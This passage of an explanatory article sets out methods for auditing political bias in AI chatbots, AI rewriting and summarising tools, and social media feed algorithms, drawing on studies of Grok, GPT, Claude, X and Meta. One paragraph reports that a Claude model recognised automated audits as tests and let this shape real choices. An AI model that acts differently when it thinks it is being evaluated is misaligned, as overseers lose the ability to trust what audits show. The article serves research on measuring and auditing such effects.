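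When Anthropic introduced the test in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new score (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran its own test of 36 pairs on two Claude models, and an outside judge found them even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. This is encouraging but imprecise, since even a perfect 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

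OpenAI looks for departures from objectivity. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. The comparison is useful to OpenAI's engineers, but a model can be less biased than its predecessors and still have a slant. The finding also predates the company's GPT-6 models.

A company's own test is useful for comparing versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), for example, reports that the new model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. A company can also run the test before release, when outsiders usually can't, and can check whether a new system prompt causes a problem. But the company chooses the definition of neutral and then trains the model to meet it. Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited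 opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and a high score shows that such efforts worked by Anthropic's standard. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of its automated behavioural audits. Those audits weren't about politics, and cheema complains that nobody knows how much the behaviour changed. But a request to praise a law, followed by an otherwise identical request to attack it, looks a lot like a test. Questions sent through real users' accounts are harder to recognise as tests.

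The hypothetical operator couldn't rely on a developer's 99% score either, because the developer tested the model before the operator added an instruction to favour B. A regulator should ask for results from the finished product, with its system prompt, search and memory switched on.

### Telling a change in the model from a change in the news

A chatbot's operator may update it the day after an audit, so Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask the same questions daily or weekly and keep the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, does this every week for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion, and a week later refusals returned to their usual level. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know why, but nobody outside the company could have noticed the change without a weekly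 record.

The LLM Election Observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied this approach to the 2026 midterms. Its researchers put a fixed set of questions to popular chatbots every few days, varying the simulated user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A: Hey AI, who should I vote for this year?*). The Princeton researchers cite the observatory as an audit that doesn't reflect how people use chatbots, since a simulated Republican has no history of conversations. But Princeton's four days of data can't show a trend. The MIT researchers told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

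Asking a chatbot the same questions on different dates lets researchers compare its answers, but it doesn't explain why they change. An earlier MIT project sent more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. Zhao (2025) reports in *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* that the answers shifted both when companies updated the models and when something happened in the campaign. If an update and a scandal fall in the same week, researchers can't tell from the daily scores alone which one caused a shift.

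The auditor can separate them by keeping the evidence constant. Suppose that in June the auditor saves every page the invented assistant finds, and that its answers average +0.2, where positive numbers favour B. In October the auditor asks the same questions twice, once with search off and the June pages pasted in, and once with live search. The answers average +0.5 with the June pages and +1.0 with live search. Since the pages were the same, the rise from +0.2 to +0.5 comes from a change in the model or its instructions. The further rise to +1.0 comes from new pages, which could reflect the news or a change in how the assistant searches. Rerunning June's search terms in October helps the auditor tell which.

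As a second check, the auditor can compare several chatbots. If they all move towards B on the day that A's leader resigns, the news is the likely cause, but a jump in only one suggests an update. The company behind the judge may update it too, so the auditor also has to have the judge rate a sample of June's answers again in October to see whether it has changed.

Auditors still need to interpret a shift that comes entirely from the news. If a court convicts A's leader of fraud, accurate answers will look worse for A, and an assistant whose average stayed at +0.2 might be omitting relevant facts. An auditor who judges answers by their fidelity to the evidence should worry more if the assistant reports A's scandal promptly but takes three weeks to mention a similar one in B.

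## Testing AI that rewrites, summarises or mediates

A chatbot that answers every question about A and B fairly can still change what other people say about them. Suppose the invented platform adds a button that improves a user's post before publication and another that summarises a long discussion. Both are AI mediation, the use of AI to rewrite, summarise, explain or reconcile what people say to each other. Because the opinions come from users, an auditor has to compare what users wrote with what their readers received.

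### A model's opinions and its edits

A language model's edits may not lean the same way as its answers to opinion questions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers asked language models to improve human-written Twitter posts on subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. Software trained on posts that people had labelled then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias is the rewritten post's score minus the original's, so a post that moves from 0.60 to 0.68 has a bias of +0.08.

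The models introduced a bias on nearly every topic. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic and scored the statements in the same way. The correlation between these stated opinions and the biases was only 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Stated opinions therefore account for about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to move other people's posts against it.

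Software scored the edits, and human readers might judge them differently. But when the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, the biases changed as expected. A conservative viewpoint, for instance, weakened or reversed the tilt in favour of abortion. This suggests the scores reflect real differences in the edits. Anyone can download eight of the nine models tested, so the results may not apply to a particular company's product.

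### How small edits can add up

A shift of a few hundredths in one post would hardly matter if it stopped there. But people read one another's posts, adjust their views and post again. To estimate the long-run effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, every person's opinion changes as follows:

next opinion = L × starting opinion + (1 − L) × average of neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them

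L measures stubbornness. Someone with an L close to 1 keeps their starting opinion, and someone with an L close to 0 goes along with their neighbours. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into

mx + (1 − m)v

where v is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and m is the weight it gives to the original. The smaller m is, the harder the AI pulls every opinion towards v.

Suppose that everyone is equally influential, that L = 0.2, m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, and that the average starting opinion is 0.5. One rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02. After the first round, the average opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. People now post from that slightly higher level, the AI raises their posts again, and the second round brings the average to about 0.528. Each rise is smaller than the one before, and the average settles at a value, a, that another round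 would not change:

a = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9a + 0.07)

a = 0.156 + 0.72a

a = 0.156 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.557

Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.5, so the long-run shift is about 0.057, nearly three times the effect of one rewrite. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes.

Amplification doesn't always happen. If people are more stubborn, with L = 0.6, the same AI moves the average by only 0.0125 in the long run, less than a single rewrite does. If the average starts at 0.7, the AI doesn't move it at all.

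The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every post passes through the AI, which pulls all opinions towards v by the same rule.
- Everyone is equally stubborn, and each person has the same total influence on others.
- Starting opinions keep their pull indefinitely, and no news or campaigning intervenes.
- Readers take posts at face value and don't discount the ones that look polished.

The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They let stubbornness vary, estimated the AI's pull from its actual edits, and had only some users adopt it. When 60% of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one rewrite. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

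These are still simulated people, whose opinions change only according to an equation. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure the effect on a live platform, and LinkedIn has since withdrawn the post-improving tool that inspired their rewriting test. A shift of 0.057 on this scale also doesn't mean that 5.7% of people changed sides or changed their votes. The model is most useful as a warning to auditors that a bias too small to notice in one post may grow.

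### One instruction at X

AI can also come between a post and its reader after publication. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok adds three sentences of context to a post. X publishes Grok's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature. They ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, which produced 1,170 sentences of context. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify which side each sentence supported, if any.

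When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the sentences supported its position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% when the post was pro-life. After allowing for repeated runs on the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (plausible range 9 to 38).

The instructions contain four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. They traced the tilt to the third, which asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) Including this guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and the researchers detected no tilt without it. A small tilt might remain, since 78 posts is a small sample.

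The same instructions apply to posts on any subject, so an auditor who searched them for the names of parties or causes would have found nothing wrong. Only running the feature with and without the guideline could show its effect. Auditors of other platforms will usually need the operator's help to do this, because they have to edit the system prompt as well as read it.

The audit covered only posts from 2016 on one issue, so Grok might treat newer posts or other subjects differently. The researchers examined the context that Grok supplied but didn't test whether it changed any reader's mind.

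### Lost accuracy and partisan tilt

Stance drift occurs when AI mediation changes the position a message expresses. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured it by having a model write a short argument for a given position on a proposition such as "We should increase fuel tax". The same model, with no record of the first step, then read the argument and chose which of five positions it expressed, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Of the nine models tested on 112 propositions with default settings, GPT-4.1 preserved the most positions, at 68.6%, while the newer GPT-5.4 preserved 59.3%. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work and letting it reason for longer raised its score to 77.5%.

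About four-fifths of GPT-5.4's drift turned a mild view into a stronger version of the same view, so a low score does not necessarily indicate political bias. The model preserved strong agreement and strong disagreement at least 98% of the time, but mild agreement and mild disagreement only about 15% of the time. Strengthening was the largest type of drift in seven of the nine models and made up about half of all drift. In the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Gemma, the most common error was reversing the position.

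Some of the loss happens when the model writes and some when it reads. Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon AI. Twenty of the arguments were supposed to agree mildly with abandoning AI, but the majority of readers judged that all 20 disagreed with it. GPT-5.4 also misread arguments that the people understood. Its reading matched the human majority 47% of the time, compared with 74% for the average individual reader. An auditor who uses a model to measure drift may therefore mistake the model's reading errors for drift.

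Accuracy and partisan tilt need separate scores. Suppose two tools each rewrite 100 posts that mildly support A and 100 that mildly support B.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts supporting A | 40 become stronger | 10 become neutral |
| Posts supporting B | 40 become stronger | 10 become stronger |
| Positions preserved | 60% | 90% |
| Partisan tilt | None | Towards B |

Tool 2 is much more accurate, but it is the only one that favours a party. Liu and colleagues measured the share of positions preserved, as in the third row, and did not test whether it differed between parties. Tsirtsis and colleagues came closer to measuring tilt because they used balanced samples of posts for and against each topic, so equal strengthening on both sides would largely cancel out.

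A tool that strengthens both parties' messages equally can still have political effects. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write about political proposals with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which texts involved AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they had used AI. In a later experiment, the AI-assisted texts moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own texts did. If A's supporters used the improvement button far more often than B's, A could gain even if the tool treated both parties identically, so the auditor should find out who uses the button.

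Users' approval of an AI's edits shows an operator that they liked the text, but not that it preserved their position. The writers in these experiments could change the AI's draft until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of drafts. Most said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, yet writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Warning them about the distortion didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the drafts.

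Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Generating several drafts and using software to select the one predicted to distort the position least cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the selected drafts also sounded less clear and confident. A company that judges its tool by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

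### Mediators and minorities

AI mediation can improve political conversations without changing people's opinions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested rewordings to one of two people in a chat about a divisive political topic. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed.

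Finding common ground is harder, because a mediator has to produce one text for people who disagree. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The procedure had four steps:

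1. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and sent the leading statements to the group, whose members voted for a winner.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their comments to write new versions for another vote.

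Participants preferred the system's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. Outside raters found the AI statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but detected no difference in whether they included the minority's view. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the round of criticism gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

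Even so, participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. The 2024 paper describes the groups as less divided afterwards, based on the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The score rises to 100 if the dissenter joins the majority, and falls to 20 if the dissenter persuades one other member. In such a group, a rising score means that the minority has shrunk, whether through good arguments or pressure to agree.

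Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI's statements caused the shifts in opinion. But a regulator who heard only that AI mediation had reduced division would not know that the majority view had gained support. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself. An auditor can at least report separately how the statement represents each side and how many people changed their minds.

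The Habermas Machine's good treatment of minorities may not extend to ordinary models summarising much larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on two sets of 1,000 opinions from Americans, one about tariffs and one about how AI was changing their lives. Participants who said their opinion differed from most people's were represented less well in the summaries than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1.

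When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions instead, they found gaps of 0.03 to 0.04, although the two methods mostly picked different people. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minorities doesn't explain the gaps. The scores came from a model that the researchers had trained on human ratings, because ordinary AI judges' ratings correlated with people's at less than 0.4. The trained model's correlation was still only moderate, at about 0.48, so the pattern across many summaries is more reliable than any single score.

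The two results are compatible. The Habermas Machine worked with about five opinions at a time, learned from participants' ratings and let them object. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that seeking approval from much larger groups might produce bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the results in stages. Participants could inspect the statement at every stage, which would help them see where a minority view had disappeared. This is still a proposal, and each extra stage could also cause a minority view to be lost.

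Underrepresenting minorities becomes a partisan problem if one party's supporters are usually outnumbered. If a fifth of the invented platform's active users support A, a summariser that neglects any small group will regularly neglect A's supporters. Models can also favour a particular side. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), researchers gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise. Centrist views made up 4% to 22% of the summaries, when an even split would have given them a third. Llama 3 models leaned right, while smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, so an auditor can't assume which way a model will lean.

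*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that how faithfully summaries of European Parliament debates represented speakers varied with their place in the speaking order, their language and their party group. Claude models favoured left-of-centre positions. For at least one summarising method, the researchers could measure the difference between parties only after they had dealt with the effect of speaking order.

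### Swapping the parties' positions

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined how the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Comet summarised 13,777 American news articles. The summaries had obvious benefits. They toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, and their accuracy barely varied with the politics of the news outlet. But they neutralised 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 23% of articles hostile to the party. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. A gap like this between parties in real texts doesn't prove that the AI treats them differently.

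This could be bias against Republicans, but Xia and colleagues suggest that the source articles may express the two attitudes differently. If journalists mostly praised Republicans with adjectives and criticised them by reporting events, for example, a summariser that dropped adjectives would remove more praise than criticism. Tests on real articles can't show which explanation is right, because party, position and wording all vary together.

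An auditor can separate them by writing matched messages. Suppose that party A in the invented country wants to cap rents and party B wants to build more homes. The auditor writes one post praising A for its rent cap and another praising B for its building plan. Two more posts swap the positions, praising A for a building plan and B for a rent cap. All four use the same sentence structure and equally strong language. The tool rewrites each post many times, and human raters score the originals and rewrites from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the party they praise. The table shows invented results for the average change in score from original to rewrite.

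| Position in the post | Post praises A | Post praises B |
|---|---|---|
| Build more homes | +2 | +6 |
| Cap rents | −1 | +3 |

With the parties' real positions, A's post loses one point and B's gains six, a gap of seven. The swapped posts show that four of those seven points come from the party's name, because a post praising B gains four points more than one praising A when both take the same position. The other three come from the position itself, since support for building gains three points more than support for a rent cap, whichever party the post praises. The average of all four changes, +2.5, is general strengthening and belongs in the accuracy score.

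The two causes need different remedies. The operator might reduce the effect of the party's name by hiding it from the model. Peters and colleagues found that GPT softened party positions less when it saw neutral labels. But hiding names wouldn't remove a preference for building over rent caps, and that preference would still help B as long as B was the party that wanted to build.

A real audit would need dozens of issues, because a model might favour one of A's policies and one of B's. The posts should avoid well-known facts, as when swapping names to check an AI judge. The raters should support different parties and not know which version is the original. Simulated readers are a poor substitute for human raters. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) found that AI models role-playing conservatives responded strongly when another AI replaced emotive words in liberal headlines,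 while real conservatives did not respond. More substantial reframing did raise real conservatives' trust, but the models exaggerated some of its effects.

When testing summarisers and mediators, the auditor should also swap which party is in the minority. One discussion might contain 80 posts supporting A and 20 supporting B, and the other the reverse, with the posts in random order each time. If the minority's views take up 12% of the summary in both cases, the tool underrepresents minorities but treats the parties alike. If B's supporters get 18% of the summary when they are the minority and A's get only 8%, the tool underrepresents both minorities and favours B.

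## Testing what a recommender does to political attitudes

Matched posts can show how a tool treats a single message, but a recommender affects people through thousands of posts over weeks or months, and they respond by following some accounts and dropping others. To learn whether the invented platform's new ranking moved anyone from A to B, an auditor has to give different feeds to comparable people and survey them afterwards. Researchers have done this with three designs, all of which randomly assign people to feeds.

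| Design | What it estimates | What outsiders need | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the algorithm off | What happens when regular users of the algorithm lose it | A chronological option in the settings | Effects that have already happened and that last |
| Switch the algorithm on | What the algorithm does to people who weren't using it | The same option, and enough people who already use the chronological feed | People who choose a chronological feed may be unusual |
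| Re-rank posts through a browser extension | What a particular ranking rule would do | Software that alters the page before the user sees it | Phone apps, and posts that the platform never sent |

Outsiders can run all three without the platform's help, but the best-known test of switching an algorithm off had the company's cooperation.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved users of those platforms to chronological feeds. The political content of the feeds changed considerably, and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes, according to Gauthier and colleagues. Stray and colleagues list three related experiments, which reduced reshared posts, demoted sources that shared the user's politics, or removed political advertisements.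 None detectably changed polarization either.

These results seemed to suggest that feeds have little political effect, but the participants had been using Meta's algorithms before the experiment, and their chronological feeds still showed any accounts they had followed on an algorithm's recommendation. If those accounts had already changed someone's views, removing the algorithm wouldn't have reversed the change.

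Other researchers went further and had people stop using Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues report that this reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment it lowered self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose posts from friends and other accounts they follow as well as the algorithm, and they gain some free time. The 2020 experiment does show, however, that researchers can ask people about their votes.

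### Switching the algorithm on at X

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching in both directions in the same experiment. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, and 4,965 people completed the final survey after about seven weeks.

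This produced two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the other measured the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
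| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the last column. Three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison, so a small sample isn't the reason.

Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization. The combined index for the two changed by 0.004 SD when the algorithm was switched on and by 0.002 SD when it was switched off. So the algorithm made people's opinions on current issues more conservative without making them identify more with the Republicans or like the other party less.

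The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the algorithm showed them more conservative content too. Gauthier and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive, since their sample was too small to compare groups reliably, but it is still a reason not to assume that a feed persuades everyone who sees it.

### Accounts that stay after the algorithm goes

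The posts the algorithm promoted are part of the explanation. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists but not more liberal ones.

To see what difference this made, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of users who had started on that setting. After seven weeks, those who had switched to the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not switched. Switching back would not have removed these posts. The comparison uses only participants who ran a browser extension, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result directly supports the explanation.

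The Meta result therefore has at least two possible explanations. Facebook's algorithm may have had little effect on political attitudes, or it may have had an effect that lasted after people stopped using it. The X experiment doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's views, because the two platforms differ in their content, users and owners' aims. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* warns against extending the X finding to all social networks, and adds that a seven-week experiment can't show the effects of years of use.

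The difference between the two switches may also arise because people who go out of their way to choose a chronological feed react differently to the same posts. In this sample they were slightly older and better educated than the others and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and the difference remained, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. A platform could settle this by giving new users one feed or the other at random. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they can't easily find people on the day they join.

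Given these results, the company behind the invented platform couldn't clear its new feed by offering to return some users to the old one. Even if those users' votes didn't move back to A, the new feed could still have moved them to B.

### Re-ranking posts in the browser

Switching between two feeds tests only what the platform already offers. An auditor testing a particular rule, such as one that demotes insults, needs to reorder posts. A browser extension can do this on a computer without the platform's permission.

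In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a participant and passed their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new list after half a second. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

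Piccardi and colleagues had already used a browser extension in an experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025. They targeted posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. The test lasted only about ten days and was limited to X, so it doesn't show whether its effect of about 2 degrees on the 100-degree warmth scale would last or would appear on other platforms.

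The experiment by Stray and colleagues lasted much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. The table shows how each of their five algorithms changed the index of affective polarization, which combined people's warmth towards the parties with their comfort having friends from each.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed reasoning, compassion or curiosity, or told a personal story | −0.015 |
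| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and fearmongering | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

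Of the five interventions, only "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News" had effects distinguishable from zero when tested individually. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, but the plausible range for that drop runs from about 3 degrees to just about zero. People cooled towards their own party and warmed towards the other, though chance could explain either change taken alone.

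The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" algorithm is close to the invented platform's rule. It removed no posts but moved them by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. The invented company could cite its results as reasonable evidence that such a rule makes people a little less hostile, leaving aside whether that counts as a benefit.

The experiment covered three platforms, but the evidence is weaker for the two other than X. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

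### Polarization and votes are separate outcomes

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ran through a presidential election, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports an effect on vote choice or on support for either party. The published list of survey questions includes none about voting. The researchers asked which party people preferred to identify each person's own party and the opposing one. They had set out to measure hostility and weren't obliged to measure votes, but the company behind the invented feed can't use the experiment to answer Party A's complaint.

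Suppose parties A and B have equal numbers of supporters, who rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100. Suppose also that two new feeds each reduce the average gap between those ratings by two points.

| | Old feed | New feed 1 | New feed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters rate A / B | 80 / 20 | 79 / 21 | 76 / 20 |
| B's supporters rate B / A | 80 / 20 | 79 / 21 | 80 / 20 |
| Average gap between own party and other party | 60 | 58 | 58 |
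| Average rating of A / B among everyone | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 48 / 50 |

Both new feeds would get the same score on a test of polarization. But the second gets that score only by making A's supporters like A less, without making anyone like B less.

An auditor can check for this pattern by reporting results separately for each party's supporters. Stray and colleagues did so, and polarization fell by about 0.03 SD both among Democrats and among everyone else. That is evidence against a lopsided effect like the one in the last column, but it doesn't show how votes changed, because equal changes in warmth can lead to unequal numbers of defections. If many of A's supporters were already close to switching and few of B's were, A could lose votes under the first new feed too.

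The experiment's news quiz shows that an average can hide differences between groups. Participants had to say which of five recent headlines were true. Overall, the altered feeds had no detectable effect on their scores. But scores fell by about 0.15 SD among participants who weren't Democrats, while Democrats' scores didn't detectably change. Each quiz used different headlines, and the later quizzes may have suited Democrats better, so the feeds may not have caused the gap. The supplement doesn't make clear whether the analysis allowed for this. Even so, an operator that saw such a gap in its own data should investigate it before announcing that the average hadn't changed.

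Gauthier and colleagues found the opposite combination on X, where opinions moved in one party's direction but polarization stayed the same. If they had measured only polarization, they would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect. Even their broader survey doesn't show that anyone changed their vote, since opinions about inflation or Ukraine are only part of what decides a vote. A test of Party A's complaint has to measure voting intention and separate ratings of each party.

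The test also has to be large. Suppose about half of voters favour B and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance threshold. Surveying two groups only at the end would take about 39,000 people in each. Surveying everyone before the experiment as well removes much of the random variation. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, about 7,500 people in each group would be enough. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, and the researchers spent over $400,000 on recruitment. An independent test of ordinary size could therefore find "no detectable effect on votes" even if the feed had changed enough votes to decide a close election.

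### Which party's values a feed amplifies

Researchers can also record what a platform's ranking shows each party's supporters, without changing the ranking. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind, which followed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then compared the posts available from accounts each person followed with the posts the algorithm showed them.

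X's algorithm tended to amplify posts that expressed respect for rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The researchers compared this with what users said they valued, using a correlation that runs from 1, if the algorithm most amplified the values a person ranked highest, to −1, if it most amplified the values they ranked lowest.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
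|---|---|---|
| Main study | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |

The accounts people followed matched their values equally well in both parties, so the difference came from the ranking. The software could produce this difference even if it treated Democrats and Republicans the same, because ranking posts about order and tradition higher for everyone would suit Republicans better.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies help to produce the gap. Both parties' supporters mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore be leading the algorithm to show her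 more posts like it. The data on individual behaviour are thin, covering 961 actions by 149 people, and fewer than 7% of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

Other research supports the idea that people react to posts they don't want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter users were less likely to prefer the political tweets selected by the platform's engagement-based ranking, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

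None of this shows which party gained. Epstein and colleagues measured what people saw and how they reacted to it, not whether they changed their minds. A Democrat who keeps seeing conservative posts might find some of them convincing, or might become more determined to vote against the people who write them. Gauthier and colleagues found little movement among Democrats a year earlier. Epstein and colleagues also left out posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and X's algorithm introduced people to conservative activists through those posts.

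The ranking may have changed since. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company adjusted the algorithm after the results came out and cut its recommendations of enraging content by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can check this claim by collecting feeds again with the same method. They should report the results for each party, because a cut in enraging posts could leave the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged.

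### People who drop out

Attrition, the loss of participants before an experiment ends, matters most when the feed itself causes it. For example, if the most hostile users find the invented platform's calmer feed dull and leave the study, the people who remain will be friendlier on average than the control group, even if the feed changed nobody's attitudes.

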